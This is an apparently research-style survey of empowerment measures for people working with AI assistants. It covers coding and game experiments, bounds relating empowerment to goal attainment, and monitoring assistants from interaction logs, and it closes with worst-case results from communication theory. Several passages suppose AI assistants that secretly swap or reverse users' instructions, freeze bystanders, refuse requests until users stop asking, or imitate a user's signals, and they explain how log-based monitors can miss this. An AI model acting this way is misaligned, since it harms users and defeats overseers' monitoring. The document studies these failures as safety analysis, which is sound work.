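$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimate, and $\eta$ sets the threshold. Boilerplate code is easy to predict, so the suggestion continues. When the programmer could continue in several ways, the probability of any one continuation drops and the suggestion ends.

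The connection with empowerment is that the information a programmer's next token carries about the later text can never exceed the uncertainty about the token itself. Typing something predictable therefore adds little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well do it. But unpredictable typing need not carry much information about what follows either. A typo, for example, can be hard to predict and still carry little information about the later text.

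The score also treats habit as a lack of influence, a mistake that channel capacity was designed to avoid. Someone who always closes a bracket at a certain point could have typed anything there. When the assistant closes it for them, it saves them some effort but gives them no new options.

This calculation uses only existing text and the next token. It includes no assistant policy and doesn't simulate how the programmer and the assistant would continue together. In place of human-written text, Ellis and colleagues trained on attempts by the language model Gemma 3 at 4,138 programming problems. They then had Gemma play the programmer on 554 new problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, training with Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

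In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but this result could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$).

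Participants accepted the Empower assistant's suggestions at a 31 percent higher rate than the other assistant's (8.08 percent compared with 6.18 percent). They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9). But the Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other made 333, so people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the Empower assistant and 21 from the other. The Empower assistant's suggestions were also about half as long.

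It is therefore hard to tell from the study how much of the preference came from stopping at decision points and how much from making fewer and shorter suggestions. The simulations are better evidence on this, because Empower also beat assistants trained to make suggestions of a fixed short length. However, the simulations used a much stricter threshold of $\eta = 0.32$, which requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 80 percent. The study with people used $\eta = 4$, which lets the probability fall to about 6 percent. People evidently liked the resulting assistant, but its suggestions went well beyond text to which the model assigned a probability near 1. Nobody measured how many different programs the participants could have written with either assistant.

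### Game characters that protect or trap the player

Empowerment has also guided characters in computer games, where designers want companions and enemies that behave sensibly in situations nobody scripted. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for a simple dungeon game. At each turn it chooses the action with the highest expected value of

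$$\alpha_C E_{\text{character}} + \alpha_P E_{\text{player}} + \alpha_T E_{\text{transfer}}$$

Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can influence the player's sensors, and it keeps the companion where it can help. The weights were 0.2 for the companion's own empowerment, 0.5 for the player's and 0.3 for transfer empowerment, with a lookahead of two steps.

The companion shot enemies that threatened the player and followed the player through narrow corridors that it would otherwise have avoided. A wounded player in this game can do everything a healthy one can, so with a short lookahead the companion initially ignored injuries until death was close. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made its calculation assume that a character's actions fail more often as the character's health declines. The companion also tended to avoid the player's line of fire, because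 it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting it. The researchers removed from its predictions any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, and called this "trust".

They made no matching correction for what the companion might do to the player. The player's estimated empowerment is lower when the companion faces the player, because the companion could attack. The paper does not specify the companion's policy within the player's lookahead, but the lower estimate suggests that the calculation assigns some probability to an attack that the companion's real policy would never choose. The resulting score resembles a hedged score, although nobody chose that probability deliberately.

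Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, created an enemy character by reversing the sign on the player's empowerment. The default weights were 0.5 for the character's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, and the lookahead was three steps. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character approached the player and blocked their path. Once it could push, it shoved the player into the lava and kept them from climbing out. In another level, it stepped on distant triggers that fired arrows at the player.

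When the character could also heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then kept the player alive with too little health to get back to the platform. The character could control a living player, which raised its own empowerment, while the player's empowerment stayed low. With less weight on its own empowerment, the character let the player die.

An enemy that lowers the player's empowerment chooses greedily, one action at a time, whereas the worst-case computation takes a minimum over whole policies. The enemy can therefore miss a trap that takes several moves to prepare. It also predicts the player's next move by giving every action the same probability. When it flies out over the lava to escape an attack, it treats the player as equally likely to follow or to stay on the platform. This assumption affects its estimates of its own empowerment and of transfer empowerment, which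 it calculates for the moment after the player's reply. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that a better model would assume the player maximizes empowerment too.

In the healing example, death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, and the character sometimes prevents it because its objective includes more than the player's losses.

The player's empowerment against this enemy is therefore only an upper bound on the worst case. Another enemy policy may leave the player with less, and finding the minimum requires searching over policies.

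### A bystander beside someone else's assistant

The assistants described so far affect one person's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant affects a bystander, using Disempower-Grid, a set of small grids that a user, the user's assistant and a bystander share. They generated 400 random layouts, and in 27 to 96 percent of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment beside the trained assistant than beside one that acted randomly.

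Both extremes come from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The one that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts, compared with 27 percent for the one that maximized the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues think the second assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its calculation already assumed a randomly moving bystander.

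In the paper's definition, the trained assistant follows its own policy while the bystander's possible futures unfold. In the estimation algorithm, however, the bystander takes one chosen action while the others move at random, and then everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the remaining two steps. The trained policy therefore affects the estimate only through the situations it has already produced, such as where the boxes are. From the same situation, the estimate would be the same whether or not the assistant was certain to freeze the bystander on the next move, so the reported rates could miss some of the harm.

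### When the assistant changes its policy

Some kinds of help would last better than others if the assistant's policy changed. For each score, the table gives the assumption behind it and what would happen if the assistant stopped acting.

| System | What the assistant does in the lookahead | If the assistant stopped acting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and laser | Stands still (implied) | The person can pass while the robot stays in the beam |
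| Blocks on a grid (AvE) | Not stated | Paths already cleared stay clear |
| Lunar lander (AvE) | Has no separate policy; random commands move the craft | The player has to steady the craft alone |
| Cooking assistant | Follows its current policy | The human has to cook without help |
| Coding assistant | Does not appear | The programmer types everything |
| Disempower-Grid | Moves at random | Boxes stay where they are, including any in the way |

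None of these experiments measures a person's empowerment after a helpful assistant has arranged the world and then been replaced by one that refuses to help or turns hostile. Disempower-Grid comes closest. It compares a trained assistant with a random one, but each acts in its own run from the beginning. Its estimator does in effect replace the trained policy with a random one at every measurement, but this is a mild test because a random assistant never deliberately blocks a path and sometimes clears one by accident.

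The simulated pilots in the lander study also flew alone, which allows a partial comparison. The error-prone pilot landed 11.6 percent of the time without a copilot and 30.7 percent with the empowerment-trained one, so most of its success depended on the copilot's continued help. But the comparison measures landings rather than empowerment, and it covers only an absent copilot, not one that works against the pilot.

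The missing test would take little compute on a grid. One could save the states that a trained assistant reaches and recalculate the person's empowerment in each one under several other assistant policies. A cleared path would still increase the person's empowerment if the assistant then stopped moving, but might not if the assistant pushed the blocks back.

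## High empowerment without reaching one's goals

A person can have great influence over their surroundings and still be unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how this can happen. They hold the assistant's policy fixed, as in any conditional computation, and compare the person's empowerment with their individual power in the same state. They place a third quantity between the two, which measures how much of the person's goal shows in the outcome.

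### Letting the person react

The calculation covers a window of $T$ steps, and the person sees the state before each action. They can therefore follow reactive rules, such as "ask for C, and if the door stays shut, walk to B", as well as fixed sequences of actions. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest amount of directed information that any such rule could produce:

$$E(s \mid \pi_r) = \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{\pi_r}(A_{h,1:t};\, S_t \mid S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

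Each term measures how much the person's actions up to step $t$ help predict the next state when all the earlier states are already known. The sum is in bits per window, so it tends to grow with window length.

Mutual information can overstate a person's influence when they react to what they see. For example, a person might raise a hand whenever they have just seen a randomly flickering lamp light up. Over eleven steps, their movements share ten bits with the lamp's history, although they have no influence on the lamp. The directed information from their movements to the lamp is zero, because the movements never help to predict the next flicker. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law that mutual information is the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations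 to actions. Here all ten bits go from the lamp to the person.

Letting the person react can change their computed empowerment considerably. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) simulated an agent crossing a narrow bridge in gusty wind to reach a large open area. With fixed action sequences, empowerment dipped in the middle of the bridge because most sequences ended in the water. When the agent could correct its course, empowerment rose steadily toward the far side. Without wind, the two ways of computing empowerment give the same result.

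Unlike directed information, the measure used by Tiomkin and colleagues also counts what the agent observes along the way. If a lamp randomly came on or stayed off, and then never changed, their measure would be one bit for an agent that only watched, while directed information would be zero. They acknowledge that a purer measure would leave these observations out, but they had no equally convenient algorithm for it.

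As with one-step empowerment, the rule that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state, and someone with a goal would usually behave quite differently. Setting a working lamp's switch up or down with equal probability achieves the maximum of one bit, but someone who wants to read would put the switch up and leave it there.

### How much of a goal shows in the outcome

Suppose the person has one of $N$ possible goals, all equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know which one watches the whole window. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the number of bits the observer learns about the goal on average:

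$$\text{Rev}(s) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi)$$

Here $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states in the window. Revelation can't exceed $\log_2 N$, and it is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever they want. They then prove a chain of bounds:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \text{Rev}(s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi) \;\le\; E(s \mid \pi_r)$$

The third quantity is the directed information that the person's actual behavior produces. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum directed information over a set of rules that includes that behavior. The assistant doesn't know the goal, so the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and revelation therefore can't exceed the directed information.

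The floor $B(s)$ comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the observer's error rate into a limit on how much uncertainty can remain. The argument requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals at once. Writing $W$ for individual power, the floor is

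$$B = \frac{2^{W}}{N}\,W + \left(1 - \frac{2^{W}}{N}\right)\log_2\frac{N - 2^{W}}{N - 1}$$

when $W$ is between 0 and $\log_2 N$, and zero when $W$ is negative. It rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the person can attain every goal for certain.

A lamp whose switch has positions for white light, darkness and green light illustrates all four quantities. The person wants either white light or darkness, never green, and picks the wrong one of those two positions one time in ten. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$, individual power is 0.70 bits.

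| Quantity | Bits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | 0.30 | Formula above with $N = 2$ |
| Goal revelation | 0.53 | The lamp indicates the goal correctly nine times in ten |
| Directed information | 1 | The person uses two positions equally often, each with a definite result |
| Empowerment | 1.58 | Three positions give three different results |

The person's slips count toward directed information because they change the lamp just as deliberate choices do. If the person's hand slipped half the time, directed information would still be one bit, but revelation would be zero.

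### Influence over things nobody wants to change

Any quantity in the chain can be large while the one before it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example for empowerment. A person stands in a hub between four rooms, next to a board of seven on-off toggles that affect nothing else. The person's only possible goals are to enter one of the rooms. The assistant can either make the toggles work and keep the rooms shut, or open the rooms and freeze the toggles. The table gives the results for a window of three steps.

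| Assistant's policy | Empowerment (bits) | Revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining any given goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles work, rooms shut | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rooms open, toggles frozen | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

With the toggles working, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of seven toggles, or wait), which gives 512 different histories over three steps, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, there are thirteen histories, because the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three times, or never enter one. An assistant that maximizes conditional empowerment would therefore give the person the toggles and keep them out of every room. Over ten steps, the scores would be 30 bits with the toggles and 5.36 bits with the rooms, and adding toggles widens the gap without limit.

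Taking the worst case doesn't help here. The minimum empowerment over these two policies is 3.70 bits and comes from the policy that opens the rooms, whereas the worst-case individual power comes from the policy that shuts them.

A designer could avoid the problem by counting only the person's location as an outcome. The toggles would then add nothing, and the person would have zero bits of empowerment with the rooms shut. But the designer would have to know that people care about rooms and not about toggles, and much of the appeal of empowerment was that it didn't require such knowledge. Individual power depends on a similar judgment about which goals to list. The list omits making patterns on the board, so if someone would enjoy doing that, the measure wouldn't count their loss when the assistant freezes the toggles.

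The toggle board is a deliberately extreme example. The lunar lander copilot that hovered instead of landing is a milder one.

### An assistant that swaps the rooms

Suppose the assistant in the door example sends the person to D when they ask for C, and to C when they ask for D. The four actions still lead to four different rooms, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits, the same as with an assistant that does what they ask. But a person who doesn't know about the swap can achieve only two of the four goals, A and B.

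Revelation also stays at 2 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out that someone who ends up in D wanted C. Individual power falls from 2 bits to 1, and the floor falls from 2 bits to 0.21.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general result. Each goal leads the person to behave in a way that produces some distribution of trajectories. Mutual information depends on these distributions but not on which goal produces which, so an assistant can shuffle them among the goals without changing revelation. If pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident before the shuffle, and the shuffle gives every goal a different goal's distribution, the person's chance of attaining whichever goal they pursue drops to zero. So no formula based only on revelation, or on any other quantity that such a shuffle leaves unchanged, can guarantee people even a small chance of success.

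The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the assumption about the assistant. An assistant that plans to swap the rooms would choose the door service if it used conditional empowerment, which is 2 bits for the door service and 1.585 bits for the key. If it used individual power instead, and the person didn't expect the swap, the door service would score 1 bit and the assistant would choose the key. Adding the swap to the policy set doesn't lower worst-case empowerment either, because the minimum is still 2 bits when the assistant may either oblige or swap.

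The harm from the swap depends on whether the person knows about it. Someone who knows can ask for D to get C, and so can attain all four goals again. For someone who doesn't know, the assistant will calculate a loss of individual power only if its model of the person includes their ignorance. An unsuspecting person might work out the swap after ending up in the wrong room once. If the assistant instead tossed a coin at each request to decide whether to swap, empowerment would be 1.585 bits and individual power would be 1.32 bits with $\zeta = 2$, whether or not the person knew about the coin. The consistent swap is therefore worse than the coin for someone who never finds out about it, but better for someone who does.

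People do adapt to some rewired controls. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, point out that shuffling the keys on a keyboard makes it harder to use but doesn't change the mutual information between keypresses and typed characters. They trained interfaces to maximize the mutual information between a user's commands and the changes that followed, with an extra term that favors interfaces where users' commands are less erratic. In a study with twelve people, the interface rotated the direction of mouse movements by an angle that it adjusted during use. It tended to settle on either normal control or a 180-degree rotation, which reversed every movement.

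One participant handled the reversed mouse by moving it opposite to the usual direction and found 90 degrees the hardest. Another reported that angles near 0 or 180 degrees were easier than those near 90 or 270. So the extra term helped the interface avoid confusing rotations, but it didn't reliably distinguish a normal mouse from a reversed one. This did little harm because participants could see at once where the cursor went. If an assistant quietly reversed an instruction with delayed effects, such as an order to buy or sell shares, the user might not discover the reversal in time.

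### How often the measures agree in random environments

Both separation results use environments designed to produce them. To find out how the measures compare in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with its own randomly drawn probabilities of producing the five possible outcomes. Each outcome was also a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the current goal.

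On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Of the original 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.69 remained because the outcomes were noisy and 0.14 because two or more goals sometimes called for the same action.

They compared how the measures ranked the 50 states of each environment, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. Because the floor rises with individual power, the last figure means that empowerment and individual power put about 79 percent of pairs of states in the same order.

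Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 percent of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 percent. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 percent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they liken it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96 percent of states in revelation. Agreement on the ranking fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. For empowerment and revelation, tau was 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes, and 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

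These conditions favor agreement between empowerment and individual power. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless toggles, and nobody has swapped the labels. The simulations also have no separate assistant whose policy could change, because their random probabilities represent the world and the assistant together. The results suggest that empowerment is a fair substitute for individual power when an environment has no irrelevant options and the person understands the controls. But an assistant that optimizes empowerment may create the conditions in which the substitute fails, as the assistant with the toggle board does.

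### Estimating a floor from interaction logs

Individual power asks how well a person would do at goals they may never pursue, and a log can't answer that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor under revelation, which an operator can estimate from records of a deployed system. It needs two numbers. $P$ is the share of windows in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. $Q$ is the share of all possible goals that an average window satisfies, intended or not, which is how often a randomly chosen goal would come true by chance. Then

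$$\text{Rev} \;\ge\; P\log_2\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-Q}$$

The proof reduces each window to one bit indicating whether the pursued goal came true. Discarding the rest can only lose information, so the result is a lower bound. Unlike the earlier lower bound, this one allows a window to satisfy several goals.

Suppose a service has 16 possible goals for its users, an average session satisfies two of them, and 80 percent of users reach their goal. The floor is then 1.72 bits out of a possible 4. If the success rate drops to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the floor drops to 0.60 bits. The monitor would also detect the assistant that swaps C and D. If users who don't know about the swap want each of the four rooms equally often, half of them fail, and the floor falls from 2 bits to 0.21.

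But the formula also gives high values when people do worse than chance. If the two-outcome lamp has crossed wires and the person using it never realizes this, they always get the opposite of what they want. Then $P$ is 0, $Q$ is one half and the floor is one bit, the same as for a lamp that works perfectly. An operator must therefore check that $P$ is above $Q$ before taking a high floor as a good sign.

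Finding out what people wanted is harder. A navigation app records the user's destination, but many conversations with an assistant contain no record of the user's goal, and approval is a doubtful substitute. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. An operator who took a positive rating to mean that the user had reached their goal would count some of these conversations as successes.

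Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because users' values and later actions rarely appear in a transcript. In the feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not establish why. One possible explanation is a change in who gives feedback, which would also complicate any floor computed from logs.

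People may also stop asking for things they don't expect to get. If an assistant keeps refusing to open D, requests for D will disappear from the log and the recorded success rate will rise. The bound assumes that people pursue all the goals equally often, so an operator would have to notice the missing requests and correct for them. That is impossible once nobody asks for D.

Other estimates from logs measure influence without using anyone's goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes such an estimate for AI agents that act through text, averaging over the situations they encounter under their current policy. Reddy and colleagues calculated the mutual information between people's commands and the states that followed in 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier experiments. This measure predicted how well people did in four of five tasks, with an average rank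 correlation of 0.43.

In one set of lunar lander games, however, the correlation was strongly negative when Reddy and colleagues looked one step ahead. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's immediate influence but kept the craft flying. When the researchers looked up to 1,000 steps ahead, the correlation became positive. An operator who monitored only immediate influence would have rated the more helpful assistance as worse.

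### What a log implies about a later policy

A floor computed from logs describes people's position under the policy that produced the logs. It can inform predictions about a later policy only as far as that policy repeats what the earlier one did. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the general problem of predicting a new policy's results from an old policy's records into two parts. The records are enough, after some reweighting, for cases where the old policy sometimes took the action that the new one would take. The other cases have no data, so one can only set bounds by making assumptions. The simplest bound assigns every unseen case the worst possible outcome.

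The same approach works for the door service. Suppose the assistant has granted every request so far and people want the four rooms equally often, so the floor is 2 bits. A new version will behave as before in 90 percent of windows and do something unprecedented in the rest. If all the unprecedented cases fail, 90 percent of people still succeed and the floor is 1.37 bits.

The guarantee weakens quickly as interactions get longer. If each window has ten steps and the new version has a 10 percent chance of doing something new at each step, only 35 percent of windows contain nothing new. The guaranteed minimum is then 0.03 bits. If every window contains something new, the minimum is zero.

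Khan and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by assuming that an action has similar outcomes in similar situations. This would help if the assistant had refused some people before and the operator could see how they fared, but not if it had never refused anyone. The method also requires the operator to know how often the new policy takes each action. After a major software update, the operator may not know this, and then has to choose a set of policies the new version might follow, just as in a worst-case computation.

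The operator also can't tell from logs of successful requests how much people depend on the assistant. The conditional score and the floor are both 2 bits whether people hold keys to both C and D or have to ask every time. Rerunning the monitor after every update would reveal that the assistant had started to refuse, but only after enough people had failed to get in. Restoring the old version would then reopen the doors if the new one had only refused requests, but not if it had changed the locks.

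## Worst-case measures from communication theory and games

Communication engineers were choosing such sets decades before anyone computed human empowerment. A radio signal may pass through interference that nobody has measured, or that an opponent produces on purpose, and the designer wants to know how much information will arrive. That amount depends on whether the interference can change, what the opponent knows, and whether the sender and receiver share a secret. When a person acts alongside an AI, the person's actions are the signal sent, the later state of the world is the signal received, and the AI's behavior is the interference.

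### One unknown channel that never changes

Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian (1959), in *The Capacity of a Class of Channels*, extended capacity from a single channel to a class of channels. The sender and receiver settle on one code, a rule for turning messages into signals and back, and it has to work for every channel in the class. Engineers call this situation a compound channel. One member of the class carries all the signals, but neither side knows which. With $W_\theta$ for the members and $p$ for the distribution of inputs, the capacity is

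$$\underline{C} = \max_p \min_\theta I(p, W_\theta)$$

The worst-case formula for empowerment has the same two operations in the opposite order:

$$\overline{C} = \min_\theta \max_p I(p, W_\theta)$$

The second formula assumes, as before, that the person knows which channel they have. The first uses a single distribution for all channels, so $\underline{C}$ cannot exceed $\overline{C}$.

Suppose an AI has wired a lamp to one of three buttons and doesn't change the wiring. Pressing the live button makes the lamp flash, and the other two do nothing. Someone who knows which button is live can press it half the time and get one bit per press. Someone who doesn't know does best to press all three equally often. The lamp then flashes a third of the time, which gives 0.92 bits per press. With ten buttons this drops to 0.47 bits, but someone who knows which button is live still gets one bit.

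Shrader and Permuter (2009), in *Feedback Capacity of the Compound Channel*, prove that feedback closes this gap when the channel has no memory, meaning that each output depends only on the current input. A person who can see the lamp tries the buttons in turn, finds the live one within ten presses and uses it from then on, so the loss is negligible over a long period. Shrader and Permuter also show that feedback leaves the compound capacity of the Gilbert–Elliott channel, which switches at random between a good state and a bad one, unchanged.

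The worst-case formula therefore suits a person who has time to find out which policy the AI is following, but it overstates the empowerment of someone who gets a single attempt. Even $\underline{C}$ may overstate it, because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity describes what is possible over many uses.

*Shannon meets von Neumann* (Jose and Kulkarni, 2018) treats the compound channel as a game. A jammer picks one channel, possibly at random, to maximize how often messages fail, and the sender and receiver choose a code to minimize it. If the person with three buttons gets no feedback and tries to send 0.95 bits per press, which is more than the compound capacity, the paper's formula gives a failure rate of one third. The AI can force that rate by choosing the live button at random. The person can keep the rate from going higher by picking two of the buttons at random and using a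 code that works whenever either of them is live.

They prove that the failure rate the jammer can force and the failure rate the sender can guarantee become equal for long messages, at all but finitely many transmission rates. Private randomization by the sender seems essential to this result. The equality also no longer holds if one judges a code by its failure rate on the worst message instead of its average over all messages.

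### When the maximum and minimum can change places

John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which each side picks probabilities for a finite number of moves and the payoff is an average over both sides' choices. In these games, taking the maximum or the minimum first gives the same result. Mutual information isn't such an average, but it is concave in the input distribution and convex in the channel, so a more general theorem applies. *Reliable Communication under the Influence of a State-Constrained Jammer* (2017) relies on this convexity to swap the maximum and minimum for a jammed channel. The swap is valid if the set of channels contains every weighted average of its members.

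The three fixed wirings don't meet that condition, so the two orders gave different values, 0.92 bits and one bit. Meeting it requires letting the AI secretly rewire the lamp at random before every press. If the AI makes each button live a third of the time, the lamp flashes equally often whichever button the person presses, and both orders give zero. Adding the blends makes the order irrelevant but also gives the AI a much more damaging option than any fixed wiring.

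For a single step, if the AI can take its available actions with any probabilities, its policy set already contains all the blends. Worst-case empowerment over that set is therefore the same in either order, and the person loses nothing by not knowing the AI's policy in advance. Over several steps, the set must also let the AI pick a policy at random at the start and remember which one it picked. A policy that depends only on the current state has no such memory, so worst-case empowerment over a set of such policies may differ between the two orders.

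### An opponent that changes the channel at every step

An arbitrarily varying channel is one that an opponent can change in any way at each step, with no probabilities assigned to the changes. In 1960, Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian found its capacity when the sender and receiver share a secret random choice of code. This capacity equals the max-min value over all mixtures of the available channels. It stays the same even if the opponent sees all earlier inputs and outputs before choosing each step's interference, because the secret random code makes the past useless for predicting the next input.

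Ahlswede (1978), in *Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, writes the same capacity with the minimum first, which is valid because the set contains mixtures of its members. He compares the opponent to Maxwell's demon and considers cases where it knows progressively more. The demon may randomize, see the current input before choosing the interference, or know the whole input sequence before the sender begins. Each increase in knowledge can lower the capacity.

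A secret code is a strong requirement, since the sender and receiver need some way to agree on it. Ahlswede showed that about $n^2$ randomly chosen codes are enough to protect a message of $n$ steps, and naming one takes only $2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits for a thousand steps. If the sender can get some information through without a secret, even very slowly, they can use a short opening stretch to tell the receiver which code they will use for the rest. The opponent can't see the transmission in this version of the problem, so it doesn't learn the choice. Capacity without a shared secret is therefore either zero or equal to the full capacity with one.

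Csiszar and Narayan (1987), in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited*, identified the condition that separates the two cases. Capacity is zero if and only if the channel is symmetrizable, which means that the opponent can imitate the sender. Let $W(y \mid x, s)$ be the probability of output $y$ when the sender's input is $x$ and the opponent's is $s$. The channel is symmetrizable if the opponent has a random rule $U(s \mid x)$, for turning a pretended input into interference, such that

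$$\sum_s W(y \mid x, s)\,U(s \mid x') = \sum_s W(y \mid x', s)\,U(s \mid x)$$

for all $x$, $x'$ and $y$. On the left, the sender uses $x$ and the opponent pretends to be a sender using $x'$. On the right, they have swapped. If the two sides are equal, nobody looking at the output can tell the real sender from the impostor.

### A counter that shows only the sum

A standard example of a symmetrizable channel works well as a model of a person and an AI. At each step, the person and the AI each add 0 or 1 to a counter, and an observer sees only the total for that step, which is 0, 1 or 2.

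If the AI always adds 0, or always adds 1, the total reveals the person's number and the person has one bit per step. If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose, a total of 0 or 2 still reveals the person's number, but a total of 1 is possible with either number. A total of 1 occurs half the time, so the person has half a bit per step.

No other random AI can do worse damage. Suppose the person adds 0 and 1 equally often and the AI adds 1 with probability $q$. The mutual information is then

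$$I = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h(q)$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of the AI's choice. Since $h(q)$ is at most one bit, the person is sure of at least half a bit. The fair coin holds them to exactly that, because against it no other choice by the person does better. The maximum and minimum can therefore change places, and either order gives half a bit.

Now suppose the person wants to send the observer one of several messages, using a published code. Tea might be 0110 and coffee 1010. The AI doesn't know which message the person has chosen, but it can pick a sequence from the same code and add it to the person's. The totals are 1120 whether the person sends tea and the AI adds coffee, or the person sends coffee and the AI adds tea. The observer must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

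With $M$ equally likely messages, the AI can keep the average error rate at or above

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

For four messages that is 37.5 percent, however long the sequences are. Repetition normally overcomes noise, but here the AI repeats the false message in the same way the person repeats the real one, so the capacity is zero. The capacity returns to half a bit if the person and the observer secretly choose one of many codes beforehand, because the AI then has no access to the code it would need to imitate.

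Limits on the AI's actions can also help. Csiszar and Narayan found that with such limits, the capacity of a published code can lie strictly between zero and the capacity with a shared secret. Suppose the AI may add 1 in at most three steps out of four. The person can then use only sequences in which slightly more than three quarters of the numbers are 1, which the AI cannot copy without breaking its limit. This uneven mix lowers the person's capacity from 0.5 to 0.40 bits per step. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) uses the term symmetrizability cost for the lowest limit that would still let an opponent imitate the sender. Capacity is positive if the sender can choose inputs that raise this cost above the opponent's actual limit.

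| The AI beside the counter | Person's capacity (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| Always adds 0 | 1 |
| Adds 0 or 1 as it likes; the code is secret | 0.5 |
| Adds 1 in at most three steps out of four; the code is published | 0.40 |
| Adds 0 or 1 as it likes; the code is published | 0 |
| Sees the person's number before adding its own | 0 |

In the last row, the AI adds 1 whenever the person adds 0, and 0 whenever the person adds 1. The total is always 1, so even a secret code doesn't help. If the AI sees the person's number but may add 1 in only three steps out of four, a secret code gives the person 0.03 bits.

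In *Shared Randomness in Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, Bhattacharya, Budkuley and Jaggi work out how many secret bits the sender and receiver must share against an opponent that sees the entire transmission before interfering. For channels on which a shared secret increases capacity, $\log_2 n$ secret bits are necessary and sufficient for a message of $n$ steps, which would be about 10 bits for a thousand steps. The counter without limits on the AI isn't one of those channels, because its capacity against such an opponent is zero with or without a secret.

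The better measure of the person's power, half a bit or zero, depends on who has to act on the result. If the person only wants to influence the counter, half a bit seems right, because no AI that chooses without seeing the person's number can remove that influence. If a bank clerk has to read the person's orders from a channel into which the AI can insert its own, zero is the better answer. A password would then restore much of the person's power without changing what the AI can physically do. An empowerment calculation based on the one-step formula would not reflect the password's value, because the result is half a bit with or without it.

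Worst-case empowerment can also depend heavily on how much of the world the person can observe. Suppose one switch controls three lamps, and at each moment the AI may cross the wires of at most one of them. Any single lamp has a worst-case capacity of zero, because the AI can cross that lamp's wires at random half the time. But at least two lamps always show the switch position correctly, so someone who sees all three and goes by the majority gets the full bit. *Reliable Communication under the Influence of a State-Constrained Jammer* describes a similar effect, in which three channels under one jammer are useless separately but not symmetrizable together.

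### Goals a person can secure against an opponent

A person with a particular goal needs an outcome that achieves it, and one that merely reveals their choice does not help them. The game matching pennies shows how much the worst case for a goal depends on information. The person and the AI each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, and the person wants the coins to match.

| What each side sees before choosing | Chance of a match that the person can guarantee |
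|---|---|
| The AI sees the person's coin | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's coin | 1/2 |
| The person sees the AI's coin | 1 |

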